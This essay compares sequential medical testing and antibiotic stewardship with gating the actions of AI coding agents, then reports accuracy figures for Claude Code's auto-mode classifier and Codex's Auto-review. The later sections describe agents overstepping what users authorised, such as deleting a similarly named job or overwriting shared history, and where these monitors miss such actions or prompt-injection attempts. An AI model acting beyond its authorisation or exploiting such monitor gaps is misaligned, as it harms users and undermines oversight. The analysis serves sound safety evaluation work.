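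Running a cheap test first does not always save money. If Monitor 1 cleared only 0.5% of actions, its cost per action cleared would be 200, compared with about 101 for Monitor 2, and running it first would waste a little money. D-dimer testing comes close to this situation in old age. A positive scan is enough for a diagnosis, so the realistic alternative to starting with D-dimer is to scan everyone. Compared with that, the blood test saves money only if its price, as a fraction of the scan's, is below the share of patients it clears. With a cut-off of 500, that share is about one in three among emergency outpatients in general but only one in twenty among those over 80. Righini and colleagues cite a study in which D-dimer testing saved a lot of money in patients under 80 and none in older ones.

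The order still does not affect the final verdict if the cut-offs are fixed, because "A and B are both positive" means the same as "B and A are both positive".

This stops being true if the first result influences the second. In the YEARS study, doctors could see the D-dimer level before they judged whether a clot was the most likely diagnosis, and a high level may have swayed some of them. PEGeD guarded against this by excluding patients whose doctors knew the D-dimer result before assessing the probability of a clot, as The Bottom Line's *PEG-eD* notes. A person or model that reviews an action after seeing another monitor's score could be swayed too. The order also matters when one result sets the cut-off for the other, as the clinical score does for D-dimer. Doctors can take the blood sample at any time, but they need the score to interpret the result.

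The second test can also perform very differently on the cases that reach it than on the whole population. In *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests*, Snowsill simulated two tests of the same characteristic, one with a strict threshold and the other with a lenient one. The lenient test had a specificity of 66% in the whole population but only 0.6% among people who had already tested positive on the strict one. Running it second would add almost no information. Running it first could still be worthwhile if it is cheaper, because it would spare many people the strict test and hardly change the final results. A small, lenient version of an expensive monitor can be useful in the same way when run first.

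### When to treat, test or wait

The rules so far take the cut-offs and the 2% limit as given. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer showed how to derive such limits from the consequences of each decision.

Let q be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating a sick patient, and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment brings an expected benefit of q × B and an expected harm of (1 − q) × H. The doctor should treat if the benefit is larger, which means:

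treat if q > H ÷ (H + B)

If treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. The larger the benefit is relative to the harm, the less evidence the doctor needs.

A test is worth ordering only if its result could change what the doctor does. Below the treatment threshold, the doctor would otherwise leave the patient untreated. The test then helps the sick patients it detects, harms the healthy ones it wrongly flags, and has a cost of its own, C, on the same scale as B and H. It is worthwhile if q × Se × B is greater than (1 − q) × (1 − Sp) × H + C. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor would otherwise treat everyone. The test then spares healthy patients the treatment but withholds it from the sick patients it misses, so it is worthwhile if (1 − q) × Sp × H is greater than q × (1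 − Se) × B + C. Solving each for q gives two limits:

lower threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + C] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

upper threshold = [Sp × H − C] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

Pauker and Kassirer describe two thresholds for the probability of disease, the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the first, test between the two, and treat without testing above the second.

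As a rough illustration, let H be 1, B be 9, and the scan's combined cost and harm be 0.1. If the scan has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%, it is worthwhile when the probability of a clot is between 1.7% and 75%. For a patient who starts at 10%, a negative D-dimer result lowers the probability to 0.3%, so no scan is needed, while a positive result raises it to about 15%, so the scan is worthwhile. Even if the scan were free and harmless, it would be a mistake to use it when the probability is below about 0.6%, because it would put too many healthy people on drugs that can cause bleeding.

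De Wit (2026), in *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*, advises that anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing, may be worth giving before the scan if the scan is delayed, the suspected clot is more severe and the patient's risk of bleeding is low. In the model, a low risk of bleeding means a small H, which lowers the treatment threshold. The doctor still orders the scan and is only deciding whether to treat the patient in the meantime.

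### The same thresholds for blocking an action

An operator can use these formulas at a gate by replacing treatment with blocking. H is then the harm from blocking a harmless action, such as lost time, and B is the damage prevented by blocking a harmful one, excluding damage that a later review could have undone. The gate should block an action if the probability that it is harmful exceeds H ÷ (H + B).

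The same alarm can therefore justify blocking one action but not another. An alarm from Monitor 1 means a 1.8% chance of harm. If a harmful action would do 19 times as much damage as a needless block, the threshold is 5%, and the gate should let the action through unless there is further evidence of harm. If it would do 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%, and the alarm alone is enough to justify a block. A gate can use a low cut-off for commands that delete data and a higher one for commands that only read files, much as doctors use different D-dimer cut-offs for different patients.

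Even when an alarm justifies a block, a second check may be better. If the ratio is still 99 and running Monitor 2 is a hundredth as bad as a needless block, the two formulas imply that Monitor 2 is worth running when the probability of harm is between 0.02% and 33%. The decisions below assume that the monitors' errors are independent.

| Results so far | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
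| No alarm from Monitor 1 | 0.01% | Let the action run |
| Alarm from Monitor 1 | 1.8% | Run Monitor 2 |
| Alarm from Monitor 1, none from Monitor 2 | 0.04% | Let the action run |
| Alarms from both | 64% | Block the action |

These decisions reproduce the "both" rule, with the less burdensome monitor first. They would change if the second check were about as burdensome as a needless block, as a slow human review might be. The second check would then not be worth running at any probability, and the operator would do better to block the action on Monitor 1's alarm alone. The operator should measure Monitor 2's accuracy on actions that Monitor 1 has flagged, for the reason Snowsill's example shows. With the modest correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, Monitor 2 would wrongly flag about 10% of the harmless actions that reach it, instead of 1%.

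### Letting the first test settle the clear cases

Many monitors produce a score, as a D-dimer test does. A single cut-off discards some of that information, because an action that scores just above it gets the same treatment as one with the highest possible score. With two cut-offs, the first monitor could block the highest-scoring actions, let the lowest-scoring ones run, and send only those in the middle to a second monitor. A cascade is a chain of checks like this, ordered from the one that uses the fewest resources to the one that uses the most, in which each check passes on only the cases it cannot settle.

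Ahmed, McClish and Schubert (2011), in *Accuracy and cost comparison in medical testing using sequential testing strategies*, compared this approach with the two simpler rules. They call the "either" rule "believe the positive" and the "both" rule "believe the negative". They call this approach "believe the extreme", because a clear first result is final and the second test decides only the inconclusive cases. For each rule, they calculated the highest sensitivity achievable at each false alarm rate. They measured cost as the share of people who need both tests.

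"Believe the extreme" was never less accurate than the other two rules, and it had the lowest cost. This held for every correlation between the tests that they tried and for every ratio of the spreads of the two tests' results. The accuracy result follows from the definitions. The other two rules are special cases of "believe the extreme", so someone free to choose both cut-offs can always do at least as well. If the upper cut-off is so high that no first result can be positive by itself, the rule becomes "both". If the lower cut-off is so low that no first result can clear anyone, it becomes "either".

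The calculations assume that test results follow normal distributions (bell curves) among both sick and healthy people. Ahmed and colleagues also tried the rules on real data, using body mass index and blood glucose to diagnose diabetes among Pima Indians. With the best cut-offs for each rule, "believe the extreme" and "believe the negative" both gave fewer false alarms than "believe the positive".

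The extra cut-off is hard to set. An operator who wants to let low-scoring actions run without a second check has to know how many harmful actions receive low scores, and may have only a few examples. A similar problem arose in PEGeD, which found no clots among the 315 patients whose results fell between the old cut-off and the new one. The later analysis found clots in 8.7% of a comparable group.

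## Antibiotics in hospital: approval before prescribing or review afterwards

HIV tests and lung scans check a patient's condition. Hospitals also check what doctors do, and their checks on antibiotic prescriptions are medicine's closest match to monitoring AI agents. A specialist can review a prescription before the first dose, which corresponds to a gate on an agent's action, or a few days into treatment, which corresponds to an after-the-fact review.

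Hospitals make these checks because doctors overuse antibiotics. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) puts the inappropriate share of antibiotic use at 30% to 50%. Unnecessary treatment gives bacteria more chances to develop resistance and can lead to a serious gut infection with *Clostridioides difficile*. When errors are this common, false alarms are a much smaller problem than in the example of 100,000 agent actions. In that example, only 1.8% of Monitor 1's alarms were correct, but 92% would be correct if 40% of cases were harmful. Hospitals struggle more with how little the specialist knows at the time of the check, and with getting doctors to act on the advice.

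### How the two methods work

Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get approval from a specialist, such as a pharmacist or an infectious disease physician, before prescribing a restricted drug. Many restricted drugs are broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria. Post-prescription review with feedback lets the doctor start the drug without approval. A specialist later reviews the case and may advise the doctor to stop the drug, replace it or change the dose.

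The review usually comes two or three days into treatment because laboratories need time to grow bacteria from a patient's blood or other samples. These cultures can show which bacterium is responsible and which drugs kill it. Tamar Barlam, a co-chair of the American guideline on these methods, told Infectious Disease News (2016) that by then the doctor can also see whether the patient is rapidly getting better or worse.

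The methods differ in authority as well as timing, because an approver can refuse a drug but a reviewer can usually only give advice. The guideline *Implementing an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Barlam, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2016) lists other differences. Approval prevents some unnecessary courses from starting, but it covers only restricted drugs, can delay treatment and needs an approver who is available at the time. Reviewers can also shorten a course and need not work every day, but reviewing takes a lot of labour, and doctors may be reluctant to change a drug while the patient is doing well.

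Approval and review have each reduced antibiotic use where hospitals introduced them. Barlam and colleagues cite a county teaching hospital where spending on injected antibiotics fell by 32% after it began requiring approval. Survival among patients with one type of bloodstream infection was 79% before and 75% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also cite a community hospital where a pharmacist reviewed prescriptions three days a week and days of antibiotic treatment fell by 64%. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* (2023) describes a pooled analysis of six observational studies with more than 14,000 intensive care patients, in which review reduced antibiotic use and made no difference to deaths.

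### Two comparisons with opposite results

Tamma, Avdic and colleagues published a direct comparison from Johns Hopkins in 2017. For four months, two medical teams worked under authorisation and two under review. After a month's break, they swapped methods for another four months. Each method covered about 2,700 admitted patients, of whom just under 30% received antibiotics.

In the two teams that started with review, antibiotic use fell and then held steady under authorisation. In the other two, which started with authorisation, use barely changed at first and then fell under review. Median use was 8 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days under authorisation and 6 under review, where a day of therapy is one day on which a patient receives one antibiotic. The flat trend under authorisation does not show that authorisation fails, because it had probably had most of its effect before the trial.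 All four teams were already using it by then, according to training slides from the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA).

Specialists also judged whether each patient's treatment followed the hospital's guidelines. The table gives the share of patients whose treatment did not.

| | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 34% | 41% |
| Review | 57% | 36% |

Authorisation led to better first prescriptions, but by the third day patients under review were getting more suitable treatment. The share of unsuitable treatment rose under authorisation, presumably because some drugs that were reasonable on day 1 were no longer needed once results arrived, and nobody was assigned to check the prescriptions again.

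*Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The hospital relied on prior authorisation until June 2009, when it lifted the requirement for many drugs and began to review patients on three of them. The study covered 55,336 patients over the 24 months before the change and the 24 months after it. Before the change, total use was falling each month by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. The study reports an increase of 9.65 per month afterwards, and hospital stays also became longer.

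The second figure, reported as an increase of 4.80, is a change in the monthly trend, not the monthly rise itself. *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback* (Jenkins, 2015) reports that use of one group of broad-spectrum drugs went from falling by 4.00 a month to rising by 0.80 a month. If the 9.65 is also a change in trend, total use stopped falling and stayed roughly level.

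Jenkins also looks at the drugs that needed approval throughout. Use of antifungal drugs increased after 2009 even though their rules had not changed, so something else at the hospital may have affected prescribing. But use of the broad-spectrum antibiotics that still needed approval did not change significantly, which fits the explanation that lifting the requirement for the others increased their use.

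The Johns Hopkins trial has the stronger design because it ran both methods at the same time and then swapped them between teams. But it was small, with four teams in one hospital.

### Why the results differ

One difference is coverage. The Pennsylvania reviewers worked on weekdays and looked at three drugs, while the Johns Hopkins trial included patients on any antibiotic. Which drugs are exempt from approval also matters. Barlam and colleagues describe a hospital that began to require approval for cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics. Resistance to one cephalosporin declined in one bacterium, but doctors used more imipenem, another antibiotic, and imipenem-resistant infections with a second bacterium rose by 69%.

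The skill of the person doing the check also matters. At one hospital described in the guideline, a dedicated pharmacist and specialist gave appropriate recommendations 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the trainee specialists who covered nights and weekends. Treatment failed in 15% of the dedicated team's cases and 28% of the trainees'. Review after prescribing also depends on staff. *Evaluation of postprescription review and feedback* (2012) studied the effect of adding review at five academic medical centres. According to Barlam and colleagues, reviewers judged 27% of antibiotic courses unjustified, and doctors accepted the advice to stop or change two-thirds of those. Antibiotic use fell at the two centres that had an established programme and dedicated staff, and did not change at the other three.

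Anderson and colleagues' trial shows most clearly what the extra days of information add. They planned to compare strict authorisation with later review at four community hospitals in North Carolina, but the hospitals refused strict authorisation because their leaders believed that doctors did not want restrictions. Instead, pharmacists checked each prescription soon after the first dose in one six-month period, and about 72 hours after the order in another. The trial therefore compares early with late review and does not test approval before the first dose.

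| | After the first dose | About 72 hours after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions checked | 1,456 | 1,236 |
| Culture results available | 28% | 53% |
| Drug judged inappropriate | 20% | 41% |
| Pharmacist advised stopping or narrowing the drug | 13% | 29% |
| Pharmacist advised changing the dose | 16% | 10% |
| Advice followed in full | 64% | 54% |

The pharmacists found twice as many inappropriate drugs at the later check as at the early one. Some of these were probably mistakes from the start that the early check could not detect, and others were sensible first choices that the patient no longer needed. The pharmacists alone judged what was appropriate, so the figures depend on their opinion. Doctors were also less willing to follow the later advice, although it was based on better information.

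Total antibiotic use was 4% lower during the late reviews than in the same months of the previous year, but it did not fall during the early reviews. This is weaker evidence for late review than it seems, because use was almost the same in the two periods, at 925 and 931 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. The contrast comes mostly from differences in use in the earlier years. The pharmacists, who had other duties, also checked only 31% of eligible patients.

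Follow-up can make doctors more likely to act on a review. *Effectiveness of Augmented Prospective Audit and Feedback in Reducing Carbapenem Use* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Seoul hospital that suspended authorisation during a medical strike in 2024. Use of carbapenems, a family of broad-spectrum antibiotics, increased. The hospital introduced ordinary review that December and added ward rounds and repeated feedback a month later. Among patients whose doctors had not followed the first advice, the share whose drug was stopped or changed rose from 25% (6 of 24) to 58.5% (31 of 53). Carbapenem use fell by 31%, although the study covers only three months of the stronger programme.

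Either method may sometimes have little to correct. Calgary's hospitals dropped authorisation in 2022, and *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in the use of the restricted drugs after accounting for trends in Edmonton, which had no such requirement. When Calgary's pharmacists then reviewed 133 patients on these drugs, only 13 needed a change. *Exploring unconventional antimicrobial stewardship models* (2026) reports on two hospitals that gave up routine review and put the effort into education, guidelines and better electronic records. Total antibiotic use did not start to rise at either hospital, though one began to use slightly more broad-spectrum drugs.

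Whether approval or review works better can also depend on when researchers measure the effect. Barlam and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 52 time series, which compared restrictive measures such as authorisation with persuasive ones such as feedback, education and reminders. The restrictive measures had a larger effect on prescribing after one month, but the two were equivalent after a year. The Cochrane reviewers preferred restriction when the need is urgent.

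### What the guidelines recommend

Barlam and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals use authorisation, review or both, depending on their resources. The CDC calls them the two most effective ways to improve antibiotic use in hospitals. Jenkins suggests that combining the two would be best, because authorisation improves the initial choice of drug and a review two or three days later helps to narrow or end the treatment.

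Review is more common than prior authorisation. *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals* (2025) found that 90% of hospitals with a programme used review and 37% used authorisation. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* (2025) found that 53% of the American children's programmes it covered relied mainly on review, 5% mainly on authorisation and 42% on a mixture.

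Hospitals that require approval make exceptions for urgent cases. Many allow doctors to give a restricted drug overnight and get approval the next day. The hospital in *Impact of an antibiotic stewardship program on antibiotic utilization* requires approval within 24 hours but lets some patients in septic shock have their first dose without it.

### Why doctors treat sepsis before the results arrive

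Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for adults, estimates that it affects 49 million people a year and contributes to 13 million deaths. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails. A patient can deteriorate within hours, long before a culture can identify the cause, so doctors start treatment on suspicion with drugs that kill the most likely bacteria.

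How long clinicians may wait before giving antibiotics depends on how likely sepsis is and how ill the patient is. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) lists the recommendations.

| Patient | When to give antibiotics |
|---|---|
| In shock, with sepsis at least possible | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
| Not in shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
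| Not in shock, sepsis possible | After rapid tests, within 3 hours if concern persists |
| Not in shock, infection unlikely | Hold off and watch the patient closely |

Doctors should also take blood for cultures as soon as possible, ideally before the first dose, because the drug may kill the bacteria that the laboratory needs to find, which would destroy some of the evidence for the later review. An operator who lets an agent act before a check has a similar reason to record what the agent saw and did.

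The evidence that an hour's delay does harm is weak. The guideline panel rates the certainty of this evidence as very low for all four rows of the table. Observational studies can understate the benefit of speed because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, or overstate it because hospitals that treat quickly may also provide better care in other ways. A trial that withheld antibiotics from patients in shock would be hard to justify.

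Prescott and colleagues cite three randomised trials that bear on the question indirectly:

- In a trial with 872 patients, emergency departments that adopted a one-hour treatment routine gave antibiotics 73 minutes sooner. The estimated risk of death was 19% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a 52% reduction to a 39% increase.
- In a trial with 60,055 patients, electronic alerts and staff training reduced deaths in hospital by 15%. The patients included people without sepsis, so faster antibiotics are unlikely to be the whole explanation.
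- In a third trial, an alert to staff and pharmacists cut the time to treatment from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alert may have speeded up other care too.

Prescott told CHEST Physician that faster diagnosis and treatment always lead to better results (*Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*). The trials suggest that faster care as a whole helps, but they do not establish how much of the benefit comes from antibiotics, or how much one hour matters for a patient who is not in shock. The panel's three-hour allowance for possible sepsis fits this evidence better than a single deadline for everyone.

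Treating on suspicion is still reasonable when the evidence is this uncertain. As with the treatment thresholds for lung clots, a large benefit and a small harm justify treatment at a low probability of disease. Organ failure may be permanent, but a doctor can stop an unnecessary antibiotic after a few days.

### Stopping what someone else started

The sepsis guideline relies on that second decision. It recommends that doctors narrow or stop treatment once the laboratory has identified the bacterium and the drugs that work against it, and suggests the same when the final cultures find nothing. Under the guideline, doctors should also stop if another illness turns out to be the cause. England's *'Start smart then focus' secondary care prescriber's checklist* gives the reviewing doctor five options: stop the drug, change it, extend it with a new review date, switch from a drip to tablets, or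 refer the patient to a service outside the ward.

According to NIHR Evidence's *Antibiotic review kit changed prescribing behaviour*, doctors find it difficult to stop a drug that a colleague started, and few reviews end with a decision to stop. The kit therefore makes stopping the default. The first prescription is valid only for a limited time, and within 72 hours the doctor must either justify a new one or let the treatment end.

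At 39 British hospitals that adopted the kit, antibiotic use fell by about 5% a year. The researchers had hoped for 15%, and they could not show that the kit caused the fall. The death rate rose by 3% a year, but only from March 2020, so the pandemic is the likely reason. Antibiotic use fell more at hospitals that built the kit into their prescription forms and trained more staff.

A hospital can enforce the same default through its pharmacy. In *Carbapenem-Sparing Antimicrobial Stewardship in Internal Medicine* (2026), doctors could start a carbapenem without approval, but the pharmacy supplied at most seven days' worth. A pharmacist helped reassess the patient on days 3 and 5, and treatment could continue past day 7 only after another assessment. Doctors were therefore free to start treatment, and the restriction applied only to continuing it, when they knew much more. Carbapenem use at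 the hospital fell by 14% from the same months a year earlier, while use of some alternatives rose.

Even a well-timed review helps only the cases reviewed. Engel-Dettmers, Al Naiemi and colleagues (2024), in *Positive effects of audit and feedback on antimicrobial use in hospitalized patients*, looked for a benefit to other patients on the urology wards of a Dutch hospital, since doctors might have applied the advice to them too. Only the patients whose treatment was reviewed benefited. In a randomised trial at ten hospitals with 21,842 admissions, *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2026), the review took place on the day patients went home. Overall prescribing at discharge did not fall, though it improved for selected patients with uncomplicated infections.

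### Acting early or knowing more

A simple model shows how much the later review affects the first decision. Let q be the probability that the patient has a bacterial infection and D the harm of making an infected patient wait for results. Let h be the harm of one day of unnecessary treatment. The results arrive after t days, a full course lasts L days, and the review ends a share r of the unnecessary courses. An uninfected patient who starts treatment at once then receives, on average:

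unnecessary days = t + (1 − r) × (L − t)

Treating at once is better than waiting if:

q × D > (1 − q) × h × unnecessary days

Suppose test results take 3 days, a course of antibiotics lasts 7 days, and waiting for the results harms an infected patient as much as 50 days of unnecessary treatment. The 50-day figure is only for illustration. The table shows how likely an infection must be before immediate treatment is worthwhile.

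| Quality of the review | Unnecessary days | Lowest probability that justifies treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ends every unnecessary course | 3.0 | 5.7% |
| Reaches everyone, and doctors follow two-thirds of the advice | 4.3 | 8.0% |
| Reaches 31% of patients, and doctors follow 54% of the advice | 6.3 | 11.2% |
| No review | 7.0 | 12.3% |

The third row is based on the coverage and compliance from Anderson and colleagues' late reviews, and on the generous assumption that the pharmacists recognise every unnecessary course. Even then, such a review saves less than one day out of a possible four. A doctor who knows that a reliable review will follow can start treatment on about half the suspicion needed when there will be no review.

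The model also fits an agent's action if we replace "treat at once" with "let the action run". D becomes the loss from delaying an action the user needs, and the unnecessary days become the harm a bad action does before and after the review. Someone who reads the agent's logs afterwards can see what the action led to, which is the same advantage the reviewing pharmacist has.

That advantage is useful only while some of the harm can still be prevented. Antibiotics are given in many doses, so a doctor who stops a seven-day course on day 3 prevents the remaining four days of treatment, but cannot undo a resistant infection that has already developed. When an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, most of the harm happens at once. In the model, t then equals L, so the term containing r disappears and even a perfect review prevents no harm.

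## Claude Code and Codex: checking commands before they run

Only a check made before an action can prevent irreversible harm. Coding agents have usually made this check by asking the user to approve each command. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let a model answer in the user's place. Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code in March and has since made it the default setting. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex, its coding agent, in April. Both companies have published accuracy figures for these gates.

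### How auto mode works

Auto mode lets most actions run without a check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these include reading and searching files, which change nothing, and anything the user has allowed with a rule. The agent can also edit files in the project folder without a check, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can reverse the edits. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic has therefore put the check mainly where harm is hard to undo. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that would allow almost anything, such as one that permits every Python command.

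The classifier is a language model that can examine an action twice. It first acts as a fast filter, answering only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before giving a final answer. This second stage can reuse most of the filter's computation, so it needs less computation than a separate check would.

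The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier was worse at catching harmful actions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, however, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up that ID or made it up.

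### What the second look gains and loses

To measure false alarms, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. To measure misses, it used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. In one overeager incident, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

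| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false alarm rate is fairly precise, since 0.4% of 10,000 is about 40 actions. The 17% miss rate is less precise because it is based on 9 misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

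Auto mode blocks an action only if the filter and the reasoning stage both flag it, which is the "both" rule from HIV testing. The table therefore implies that the reasoning stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, which reduces the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also clears about 11% of the correct alarms, which reduces sensitivity from 93.4% to 83%. The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the filter flags, so it cannot catch the 6.6% of actions that should be blocked but that the filter misses.

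Suppose that 1 in 1,000 checked actions is harmful. For 100,000 checked actions, the results are as follows.

| | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The reasoning stage runs on about 8,600 of these actions, or under 9%. The two stages together therefore use less computing than reasoning about every action would, if reasoning about an action takes at least 1.1 times as much computing as filtering it. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built a similar cascade before auto mode existed. Anthropic reports that a small model in that cascade approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

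The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the predictive value, which would be 15% with a miss rate of 30% and 19% with a miss rate of 9%. The unknown base rate matters far more. Only 2% of blocks would be correct if 1 in 10,000 checked actions were harmful, compared with 68% if 1 in 100 were.

In the example, the reasoning stage prevents about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about ten more harmful actions, or roughly 780 needless blocks prevented for each additional harmful action. This is worthwhile if the average harmful action does less than 780 times as much damage as a needless block. Deleting a company's live database probably does more damage than that, so an operator might want to block such commands whenever the filter flags them.

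The two stages probably share many errors, as repeated HIV tests do, because they use the same model and nearly the same input. But the reasoning stage clears 95% of the filter's false alarms, so few of those can come from shared errors. Most must come from the filter's speed and its instruction to block if in doubt.

### Danger is easier to recognise than permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

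Two outside groups have tested this weakness with deliberately vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, without fully specifying what the agent could touch. Of the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on Codex. Claude Code's gate missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 37% of permitted ones. Codex's gate missed 78 of 84 forbidden actions (93%) and blocked 10% of permitted ones. The researchers could not show that either product's gate blocked forbidden actions more often than permitted ones.

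These results reflect gaps in the requests more than flaws in the gates. Yang and colleagues also tested a third product, Qwen Code. Across all three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared only in the benchmark's answer key. No checker could have known, for instance, that the user wanted to delete only their own files. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the gates judge the same actions again.

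| | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its classifier does not always give the same answer. On three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Stating the rules helped even more when the agents received them before any command reached the gate. When the agents started the tasks afresh with the rules in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But these rules were complete because they came from the answer key, and a real user would probably leave some out.

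Using a stronger model as the checker did not have a similar effect. Codex's misses did not fall. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the reasoning-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later test with more obvious dangers, in which researchers put a clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 coding sessions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, far more than the human testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a new set of attacks, the revised classifier missed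 7%, compared with 12% for the old one. It caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

| Harmful actions tested | Missed by auto mode's classifier |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after changes (Anthropic, August) | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
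| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Vague requests (Yang and colleagues, November) | 54% |
| Vague requests (Ji and colleagues, April) | 70% |

The figures in this table differ mostly because they come from different cases, as they did for the HIV differentiation test. The August figures are therefore not evidence that auto mode has improved since March. An operator who needs a sensitivity figure for planning should use the row whose cases are most like the mistakes their own agents make.

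### Auto-review: checking only what leaves the sandbox

Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits what its commands can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. To do anything else, it has to ask for permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. They gave the decision to a separate agent because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

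According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the conversation, the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the results of actions. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against the user's authorisation. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. This can let forbidden actions through. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules in the request, the reviewer rated 30 of the forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them. In nearly all 16 cases, its explanation described the action as small, contained or reversible.

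Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied, agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the agents would have interrupted their users 720 times instead of three. The reviewer's error rates can't be calculated from the snapshot, because nobody reports how many of the seven denials were justified or how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Even if all seven denials were wrong, false alarms would make up only about 1% of reviewed actions.

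Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, or sensitivity, on synthetic cases because real traffic at OpenAI contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. They also tested prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. The reviewer denied 99.3% of the resulting attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure falls to 90.2% if destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI regards many of those additional misses as too minor to block.

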